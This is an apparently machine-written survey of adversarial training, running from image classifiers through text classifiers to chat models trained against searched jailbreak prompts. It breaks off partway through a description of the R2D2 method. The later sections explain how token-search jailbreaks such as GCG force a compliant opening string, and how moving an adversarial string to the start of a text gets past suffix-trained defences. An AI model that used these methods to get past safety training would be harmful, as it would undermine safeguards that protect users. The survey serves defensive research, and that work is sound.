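# Adversarial training for language models, vision-language models and reinforcement-learning agents

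## How adversarial training works on image classifiers

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to withstand inputs chosen to make it fail. Each round searches for inputs that the current model gets wrong, then updates the model to get them right. The updated model has new weak spots, so the two steps repeat until training ends.

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast way to make adversarial examples and trained networks on them. Researchers have since applied adversarial training to text classifiers, chat models, software agents and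 programs that learn by trial and error, mostly with heavy modifications. Image classifiers still have the longest record of measurements.

Most of those measurements use a few public image collections. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

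### The min-max objective

A neural network computes its answer from a long list of numbers, its weights, which the formulas write as θ. For a picture x with correct label y, a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network's answer is, and ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the adversarial version into one formula, which later work on images has largely kept:

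min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data, δ is a change to the picture, and S is the perturbation set, which contains all the changes the attacker may make. For pictures, S usually lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most a small amount ε, which is called an ℓ∞ bound. An ℓ2 bound limits the overall length of the change, and an ℓ1 bound limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. On CIFAR-10 the usual ε is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

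The inner maximum in the formula is a search, with the weights fixed, for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is an update to the weights that makes the network do better on the changed pictures, which are held fixed. If the weights brought this worst-case loss close to zero, no change in S would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used to find it. This is a much stronger guarantee than resistance to one known attack, but it depends on the search getting close to the true maximum and covers only the changes in S.

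The outer update replaces each picture in a batch with the damaged version that the search found, keeps the label, and takes a normal gradient step on the weights. The worst picture changes when the weights change, so it isn't obvious that this step lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, an old result in optimization, shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst input is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Neural networks aren't quite smooth and the search only approximates the worst input, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway and saw the adversarial loss fall steadily through training.

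### A classifier with three weights

An example classifier has three inputs with the weights (2, −1, 0.5). It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and answers "yes" if the total, called the margin, is above zero. For the input (0.3, 0.2, 0.4), where "yes" is correct, the margin is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6.

If an attacker may change each input by at most 0.2, the best attack lowers the two inputs with positive weights and raises the one with the negative weight, each by the full 0.2, which gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.2). Each change reduces the margin by 0.2 times the size of the corresponding weight. Together they reduce it by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7, to −0.1, which flips the answer.

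The same sum explains why invisible changes to an image can greatly affect a classifier's output. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. If a linear classifier gave each a weight of around 0.1, moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that worsens the classification would shift the total by about 9.6.

The next step is to train on the attacked input. With the standard logistic loss and "yes" as the right answer, a gradient step adds a multiple of the input to the weights, and the multiple grows as the margin falls. At a learning rate of 1, the multiple is about 0.35 for the clean input and 0.52 for the attacked one.

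| | Weights | Sum of absolute weights | Margin, clean input | Margin, worst input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, −1, 0.5) | 3.5 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| After a step on the clean input | (2.11, −0.93, 0.64) | 3.68 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| After a step on the attacked input | (2.05, −0.79, 0.60) | 3.45 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

Both steps raise the clean margin by the same amount. The step on the clean input also increases the sum of absolute weights, which lets the attacker reduce the margin further, and the worst-case margin stays negative. The step on the attacked input shrinks that sum, mainly by pulling the second weight towards zero, and the classifier now classifies both inputs correctly. For a linear classifier, adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with every margin reduced by ε times the sum of absolute weights.

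### One gradient step or many

The attack on the three-weight classifier is an instance of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the recipe that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the signs of these values and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On a linear classifier, no other attack that changes each pixel by at most ε does better. A deep network is nonlinear, so a change that raises the loss near the original image can lower it once the pixels have moved a few brightness levels.

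Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π puts it back at the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and an ε of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale, starting from a random point inside the allowed range. Seven steps of 2 could move a pixel by 14, so the search can reach the limit, move along it and turn back.

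The loss has many separate peaks inside the allowed range, so PGD might stop on a low one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. The team conjectured from this that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies only on gradients, and that a network which resists PGD will resist those attacks too. They acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that no gradient method finds.

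The search method strongly affects what the network learns. At large ε, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples overfitted to the narrow set of pictures FGSM produces. They had no resistance to PGD and did poorly on clean pictures too. Later variants add random noise before the single step, which helps but does not always prevent overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared one such variant, N-FGSM, with 10-step PGD training on CIFAR-100 at four perturbation sizes. At the smallest, N-FGSM kept 22.7% accuracy under attack against 23.8% for PGD, a small loss for a search that takes much less computation. At the largest, N-FGSM fell to 0.0%, while PGD kept 4.1%. This sudden failure is called catastrophic overfitting. A modified single-step method in the same comparison avoided it and kept 3.5%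 accuracy at the largest size.

### Measured robustness, 2017 to 2026

Researchers in this field report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that the model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attacker changes them.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ordinary network in Mądry and colleagues' experiments had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. Their adversarially trained network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran, 100 steps of PGD from 20 starting points. Results were worse on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same architecture with ordinary training had 95.2% accuracy on clean images. They called the CIFAR-10 figures "still far from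 satisfactory" and expected larger networks to help. Their experiments had already shown that size mattered, since very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training worked on them.

RobustBench has been the standard public leaderboard for adversarial robustness since 2020. It tests submitted models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. On its list from around the end of 2020, an ordinary network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' network had 44.04% robust accuracy, slightly below the figure they reported, and the best entry had 65.87%.

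*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table gives the most robust model for each ℓ∞ benchmark. The last column gives the average drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training, over those models for which Bunzel found an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture.

| Benchmark | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost |
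|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points (30 models) |

The three leading models all add the same technique to adversarial training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) took networks that others had already trained adversarially and inserted an operator that removes small variations of an internal feature around its average but keeps large ones. This raised the best CIFAR-10 model's score from 73.71% to 75.28% and the best ImageNet model's from 59.56% to 62.12%. The best CIFAR-10 result from training alone is therefore 73.71%.

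The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and its ImageNet results probably lag behind the research. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% robust accuracy with a model of about a billion parameters trained on roughly a billion images. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54% under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy depends heavily on ε, so these figures are comparable with the leaderboard's 62.12% only if they were also measured at ε = 4/255. Still, both results suggest that scale has improved robust accuracy on ImageNet more than anything else.

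### The costs

The most direct drawback of adversarial training is the compute it needs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with the usual 10-step search takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. They also produced the 73.71% model, which they designed by fitting scaling laws (formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its data). These showed that the previous record holder had used too large a network on too little data. A rebalanced network with less than a third of the parameters beat it by about one point with the same training compute. The formulas also predict that CIFAR-10 robustness will rise slowly and level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000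 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The exact figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated from runs a billion times smaller, but it would have to be too high by many orders of magnitude for adding compute alone to be a practical way to get there.

Adversarial training also costs clean accuracy. Some features of a picture help to classify it and are also easy to reverse with a change of size ε; a robust network has to stop relying on them. Part of the gap in published comparisons comes from elsewhere, because the top ordinary classifiers use different architectures: against the best of those, the average CIFAR-10 loss in Bunzel's data is 12.0 points, against 7.9 for identical architectures. The ImageNet estimate of 8.5 points is the more solid one, since every robust model there had an identical counterpart, though differences in training recipe remain. Some training losses let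 the developer choose how much to give up. The most common, TRADES, adds two terms:

L(θ, x, y) + β · D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. In the second, f(x) is the network's output probabilities, and D measures how far an attack moves them. A larger β makes the outputs more stable under attack but lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5.

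Running adversarial training for too long causes robust overfitting, whereas extra training does little harm in ordinary image training. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls, sometimes by several points. The network has learned to resist attacks on the particular images it has seen. Stopping training early is the simple remedy. The problem persists at larger scale. Wu and colleagues encountered it on ImageNet, where the loss oscillated before the overfitting began.

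More data is the better remedy, and adversarial training needs a lot of it. Two CIFAR-10 entries from October 2020 on that year's RobustBench list used the same architecture, but the one trained with extra images had 65.87% robust accuracy and the one without had 57.14%. CIFAR-10 supplies only 50,000 training images, so researchers now generate more with image-generating models. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network used 300 million synthetic images. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues caution that synthetic images may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores. If so, the leaderboard overstates how well these networks would do on new photographs, though the ranking among models trained with similar synthetic data could still be correct.

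Adversarial training protects less well against perturbations outside the set used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at an ε of 0.3, did well up to that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. Wang and colleagues' largest ImageNet model has 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks, but 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, which can concentrate the change in a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under all three kinds of bound and also reports worst-case failures that a single-bound test misses. Many changes that leave a picture recognizable exceed any small pixel bound. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists rotations, shifts of position and changes of hue as examples, and cites work in which hue and saturation changes alone reduced the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks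 to below 10%. A slightly rotated photograph differs from the original by far more than 8/255 at many pixels, so training against small pixel changes gives no reason to expect resistance to rotation.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. An attack can fail because no damaging input exists or because it didn't find one, and both cases count as robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

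The three-weight classifier shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose each input value is rounded to the nearest tenth before the multiplication. A tiny change to the input then almost always leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and FGSM, which needs its sign, doesn't move the input. A tester would record a failed attack. Yet rounding doesn't change the input (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), which still produces a margin of −0.1. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient and find that input in one step.

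FGSM is a static attack here, fixed in advance and applied the same way to every model. The attacker who skips the rounding uses an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven owed their good results to broken or uninformative gradients. Adaptive attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one in part. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was among the defences that held up. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues found that many newer defences still fell to adaptive attacks, including some whose designers had tried to test against them.

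Four published defences on RobustBench's old list, with clean accuracies between 89% and 94%, scored between 0.00% and 1.35% under AutoAttack. However, AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks. RobustBench's maintainers say that adaptive tests are valuable but too slow and too individual to standardize, and they restrict which kinds of model may enter so that a fixed attack gives a fair estimate. This approach is reasonable for adversarially trained networks without extra components. It is much less safe for a new type of defence, where a claim of robustness needs to be tested with an attack built with full knowledge of how the defence works.

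An attacker can also try more than once, so a model that usually withstands a single attempt may still be broken by repeated ones. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases that an attack breaks, and ASR@k is the share broken by at least one of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so ASR@100 is about 63%.

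That calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If the 1% average came from one test case in a hundred that always breaks and ninety-nine that never do, a hundred attempts would still break only 1%. Image attacks are closer to this second situation. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, a single run of 100-step PGD left 8.2% of the test images misclassified, and taking the worst of 20 runs left 10.7%. If the runs had been independent, 20 of them would have left about 82% misclassified. There is no general rule for converting a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate, so a tester has to run the attempts.

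### Four conditions that images meet

Adversarial training on images relies on several convenient properties of the data, one of which is that the inputs are continuous. A pixel can get slightly brighter, so a gradient step produces another valid image, and the inner search for adversarial examples can follow the gradient. Text has no in-between values, so attackers on chat models often search over tokens, the word fragments that these models read. If a model also accepts images, its image encoder gives attackers a continuous input.

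The objective scores x + δ against the label of x, so it also assumes that the attack doesn't change what the picture shows. For ordinary pictures at 8/255 that is mostly true, but less so than researchers long supposed. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures on which AutoAttack beat their best network to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. They judged 727 invalid, either because no clear object remained or because the picture now showed a different one. If people would get all the other attacked pictures right, human accuracy on the full test set is about 90%, close to where the scaling laws level off. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. The panel was small, and a strict one could judge validity differently, but the result suggests that part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is due to flaws in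 the benchmark.

Adversarial training also requires a known right answer. Every picture in the training set has a label, so the program can compute the loss for any attacked version instantly and without a judge. A request to a chat model has many acceptable replies, and people may disagree about whether a given reply counts as a failure.

The examples are also independent. Misclassifying one image has no effect on the next, so the inner search can attack each image separately and the objective can average the losses. When a program steers a vehicle, however, an error at one moment changes the situation it faces next, and errors can compound.

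## Text classifiers: perturbing word vectors or swapping words

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. As with images, its training examples are labelled and independent, but its inputs are discrete. The classifier splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of perhaps a few hundred real numbers. The rest of the network works only with these vectors.

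The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, so an inner search can calculate which way to move the vector for "good" to make a film review look more negative. But a small step in that direction ends at a point that no text can produce. Rounding to the nearest real word usually returns "good", and switching to a more distant word can change the loss by an amount that the gradient at "good" doesn't predict.

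Researchers have used two approaches to adversarial training for text classifiers. Some perturbed word vectors and trained on the results, which do not correspond to any actual text. Others used only real words and searched lists of synonyms for replacements.

### Perturbing embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the embeddings of an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text one word at a time. They joined the embeddings of a text into one long vector s and changed it by

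r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ)

Here p is the probability the network gives the correct label y. The gradient g points in the direction that increases p, so the minus sign makes r point in the direction that decreases it. Like FGSM, this search takes a single step, but it limits the length of the change across the whole text instead of the change to each number. The training loss is the loss on s plus the loss on s + r.

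This method has a loophole that images don't have. Pixel values have a fixed range, but a network learns its own embeddings. If training multiplied every embedding by ten and divided the next layer's weights by ten, the outputs would stay the same and a perturbation of length ε would have a tenth of its former effect. The adversarial loss would fall without the classifier becoming any more stable. Miyato and colleagues closed the loophole by normalizing each embedding v:

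v̄ = (v − E[v]) / √Var[v]

E[v] and Var[v] are the mean and variance of the word embeddings over the whole vocabulary, weighted by each word's frequency in the training texts. The normalized embeddings keep the same overall scale however large the raw embeddings grow.

Their main test used IMDB, a collection of film reviews with 25,000 labelled for training, 25,000 for testing and 50,000 unlabelled. Adversarial training reduced the test error from 7.39% to 6.21%. Training with random noise instead reduced it only to 7.20%, because a random direction in such a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient and hardly affects the loss.

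A variant called virtual adversarial training did better still, with an error of 5.91%. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities, then penalizes that change. Neither step needs a label, so the network can also learn from the unlabelled reviews. Some of the improvement came from this extra text, since random noise applied to the same reviews gave an error of 6.78%. On Rotten Tomatoes, a small set of short review snippets, however, the variant raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on millions of unlabelled reviews outweighed the loss on a few thousand labelled snippets, which made the network's predictions stable but often wrong.

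Adversarial training also improved the word embeddings. Before it, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", because the network had first learned to predict words in running text, where the two appear in similar contexts. Afterward, "bad" was 19th. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep its answer the same when a word vector moves a small step, so the network couldn't classify both words correctly if such a step turned "good" into "bad".

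Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, brought the idea to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that developers pretrain on large amounts of text and then fine-tune for a particular task. FreeLB runs PGD on the embeddings for K steps. Each step needs a pass back through the network, which also yields the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Standard PGD training uses only the weight gradient at the final perturbation. FreeLB averages the gradients from all K steps and updates the weights once, so that it approximately minimizes

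(1/K) · Σₜ L(f(X + δₜ), y), for t = 0, …, K − 1

where X stands for the embeddings and δₜ for the perturbation after t steps. The network therefore trains on K versions of each text, with perturbations of different strengths. FreeLB doesn't normalize the embeddings. It applies only to fine-tuning, which starts from embeddings that pretraining has already shaped, so they may have less opportunity to grow, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

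On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of a small BERT model from 78.3 to 79.4. An ensemble of seven large RoBERTa models trained with FreeLB reached 88.8, compared with 88.5 for the earlier RoBERTa entry. The gains are modest, but adversarial training on images usually lowers clean accuracy. Part of the difference probably comes from how researchers choose ε. Image researchers base it on what an attacker may do, while Miyato and colleagues chose the value that worked best on held-out reviews, so they could pick a perturbation small enough to help.

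Better test accuracy doesn't show that a classifier can resist attack, because nobody wrote the test reviews to fool it. Miyato and colleagues said they didn't intend their method as a defence, since an attacker supplies text and presumably can't change the embeddings directly. Zhu and colleagues argued that an attacker who can move embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who can only change words. This is true only if the embeddings can move far enough to reach those of the replacement words, and Zhu and colleagues kept the movements small to preserve the meaning. They measured the models' stability against perturbed embeddings but didn't test them on altered text.

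### Swapping words for synonyms

A text classifier with high accuracy on clean text can still fail on most inputs when an attack swaps words. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) fine-tuned BERT on IMDB with standard training and got 93.97% clean accuracy. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, then succeeded on 85.0% of the reviews it attacked.

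For word-swapping attacks, the perturbation set is defined by a list of permitted replacements for each word. A common method, which Alzantot and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes up to eight of a word's nearest neighbours within a maximum distance, using word vectors already adjusted to keep antonyms far apart. A language model then removes replacements that make the sentence too improbable. Even short lists produce a huge number of texts. If each of 20 words has eight possible replacements, there are 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ versions per IMDB review.

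A single swapped word can reverse the meaning of a review, whereas a slight change in brightness leaves a picture's content the same. Choosing replacements from synonym lists reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Meaning also drifts if an attack replaces a word and then replaces the replacement, as Alzantot and colleagues' original attack could. When Jia and colleagues linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours, chains of these links connected 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore drew every replacement from the original word's list and allowed only one replacement per position.

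Some attacks get their replacements from a language model that fills in a blank, which is more likely to change a sentence's meaning than using a synonym list. In "the acting was ___", both "superb" and "dreadful" fit. If an attack swaps one for the other but keeps the old label, it counts a correct answer as a failure, and adversarial training on the example teaches the classifier the wrong label. Yoo and Qi trained one BERT model on each kind of replacement. Clean accuracy on IMDB rose to 94.49% with synonym lists and fell to 93.05% with blank-filling.

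### Training on the worst swap

There are too many combinations of replacements to try them all, so most attacks replace one word at a time. TextFooler decides which word to replace first by deleting each in turn and rerunning the classifier, which can take hundreds of runs for a long review. Yoo and Qi's method, A2T, ranks the words by the size of the loss gradient at each embedding, which takes one forward and one backward pass. It then replaces words in that order with synonyms from a stored list, checking that each synonym has the same part of speech as the original word and that a small language model still scores the text as similar to the original. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268.

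Word-swapping attacks are still too slow to run before every weight update, as is done in adversarial training on images. A2T instead generates adversarial examples against the current model once per pass through the data, stopping when it has enough to equal 20% of the training set. It then trains on the original and altered texts together. On IMDB, this training reduced the success rate of the A2T attack itself from 42.9% to 12.7%. It was less effective against TextFooler, which still succeeded 66.0% of the time.

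A static test, which uses examples altered in advance, would have hidden this weakness. When Yoo and Qi gave the A2T-trained model 1,000 reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT, it classified 93.96% correctly. IMDB was the most favourable of the four datasets. On Yelp's restaurant and business reviews, TextFooler's success rate rose slightly, from 55.9% to 57.9%.

*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) introduced a gradient-based synonym attack about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier one, which made more adversarial training possible. But several additions to the training loss that had helped on images made models less robust on text.

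Jia and colleagues avoided the search altogether with interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates a limit that the worst swap can't exceed. For each position in the text, IBP draws the smallest box around the embeddings of all the permitted words, recording the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. It then carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time and ends with an upper bound on the loss. The training loss combines this bound with the ordinary loss:

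(1 − κ) · L(clean text) + κ · (upper bound on the worst-case loss)

During training, the weight κ rises and the boxes grow from single points to full size. Each box is a region of embedding space, like the one in FreeLB, but it is built to include every permitted word.

The bound can be much too loose. Suppose the embedding of "good" is (1, 1), that of its synonym "fine" is (2, 2), and the next layer subtracts the second number from the first. The result is 0 for both words. But each coordinate ranges from 1 to 2, so IBP also includes the points (1, 2) and (2, 1), which belong to no word, and reports a range from −1 to 1. Each further layer can widen the error. Jia and colleagues therefore added a layer that learns to rearrange the embeddings so that the boxes fit tightly. Without it, they couldn't certify more than 52.2% of their development reviews.

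The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly combines and changes the most damaging ones. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews for which the bound proves that no permitted combination of swaps causes an error.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
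|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, with four randomly altered copies of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy and the certificate gives a lower limit, so the IBP network's true robust accuracy on these reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%. This robustness came with lower clean accuracy, 81% compared with 89% for the ordinary network. The IBP network scored only 86% even on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. The guarantee covers only the listed swaps, not insertions, deletions or paraphrases. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied similar bounds to swapped characters as well as synonyms.

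IBP did not scale to the larger models that soon became standard. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found that IBP's bounds grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use on BERT. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

### Do larger models resist better?

Most of this work dates from before 2023 and used models no larger than RoBERTa. Research has since moved to much larger language models and to attackers who add arbitrary tokens to a text instead of replacing words with synonyms. Classifiers remain important as spam and content filters, and they are convenient for studying how robustness changes with model size because their tasks have clear right answers.

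Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the largest such study, mostly at the research organisation FAR.AI. They turned ten models from the Pythia family into classifiers, with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and added Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion. There were six classification tasks:

- detecting spam
- judging whether an IMDB review is positive
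- picking the more helpful of two conversations
- picking the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- checking which of two words is longer

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests.

All three attacks add a meaningless suffix to the text, which rarely changes the correct answer. RandomToken tries random ten-token suffixes until one works. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven best partial suffixes at each step. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the strongest attack, starts with ten arbitrary tokens. It uses the gradient to shortlist single-token replacements, runs the model on a batch of them and keeps the best. This avoids the discreteness problem because GCG uses the gradient only to find candidates, which it then tests as real text.

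The team measured compute in arithmetic operations. For a model with N parameters that processes D tokens, they counted 2ND operations for a forward pass, 4ND for a backward pass and 6ND for training. Their totals for adversarial training include both the inner search and the weight updates. Because each step of an attack takes more compute on a larger model, they often expressed the attack's compute as a fraction of the target model's pretraining compute. Pretraining the largest Pythia model on 300 billion tokens took about 2 × 10²² operations, so an attack that uses a millionth of that takes about 2 × 10¹⁶.

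Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to break than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were also mixed. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models did refuse more reliably under attack, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training those models had already received. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found a less consistent benefit in Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more effort to attack, but their resistance to jailbreaks didn't improve to the same extent, and the benefit of size depended on the attack.

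Adversarial training worked much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. They lengthened the attack's search each round because a fixed attack soon stopped finding failures. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on clean data usually held steady or rose. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall. Models that started out more robust remained so, but the gap did not widen.

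Real attackers may not use the attack from training, so the team also tested the Pythia models on other attacks:

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | BEAST suffix | Models of every size became much more robust |
| RandomToken suffix | GCG suffix | Small models improved from over 95% attack success to under 75%; large ones improved less |
| GCG suffix | GCG string inserted 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their robustness; small ones improved slowly or stalled |
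| GCG suffix | GCG string at the start of the text | No size improved reliably |

Training against a strong search also protected against a weaker one, as on images. Moving the adversarial string to the start of the text defeated the defence at every model size, though the team ran this compute-intensive test only once. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to discount odd text near the end rather than irrelevant text anywhere. An attacker could therefore get past a model trained only on suffixes by trying a different position.

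Howe and colleagues also compared how the computation needed for attack and defence grows. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, an attacker needed less than double to keep the success rate at 2%. The attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger, and the team suggests that it could eventually reverse, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested. The comparison is also between training, which a developer does once, and attacking a single input, so it doesn't show which side would use more computation in total.

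The result also depends on the inner search. GCG has to run the model on many candidate texts at every step, and Howe and colleagues point out that searching over a model's internal vectors finds training examples with less compute. This would let a defender run more rounds with the same compute, and could give the defender the advantage.

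## Chat models trained on searched jailbreak prompts

A chat model writes free text one token at a time instead of choosing from a list of classes. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x, written p(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malware. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. In adversarial training against jailbreaks, developers search for such prompts and train the model to refuse them.

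### From stable labels to safe outputs

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, contrast classifiers, which need stable labels, with chat models, which should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. An attacker who wants working malware doesn't care whether the final prompt resembles the first attempt, so the inner search is not confined to a small ball around an input.

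Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench* that training on small perturbations makes a network smoother, meaning less sensitive to changes in its input, while training on jailbreaks restricts what it can output. Training on jailbreaks also avoids a problem with text classifiers, where a swap can change the correct label, because a harmful reply is wrong however much the search has altered the prompt. But there is no limit on how the prompt can be altered, so training cannot cover every possible change.

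### Searching over tokens

Even a narrow type of attack has an enormous number of variants. Many automated jailbreaks keep the harmful request and add a suffix of about 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10¹⁰².

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the token search that Howe and colleagues used on classifiers, also works on chat models, but it needs a new objective, because a harmful request has countless harmful replies. GCG uses a stand-in, a short target string t that opens a compliant reply, and looks for the prompt that minimizes

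L_GCG = −log p(t | x)

A model that has started to comply tends to continue.

The search is slow. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes for one prompt at GCG's default settings. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes per prompt on an A100, a data-centre chip, for a model with 7 billion parameters. In 2023 Jain and colleagues avoided the search by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with poor results.

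### R2D2: a pool of attacks that lasts through training

Mazeika and colleagues' own method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), spreads the search over the whole training run. It keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each consisting of a prompt and its target string. Every iteration has three steps:

1. Draw eight test cases at random from the pool.
2. Improve each prompt with five GCG steps against the current model, and keep the improved version in the pool.
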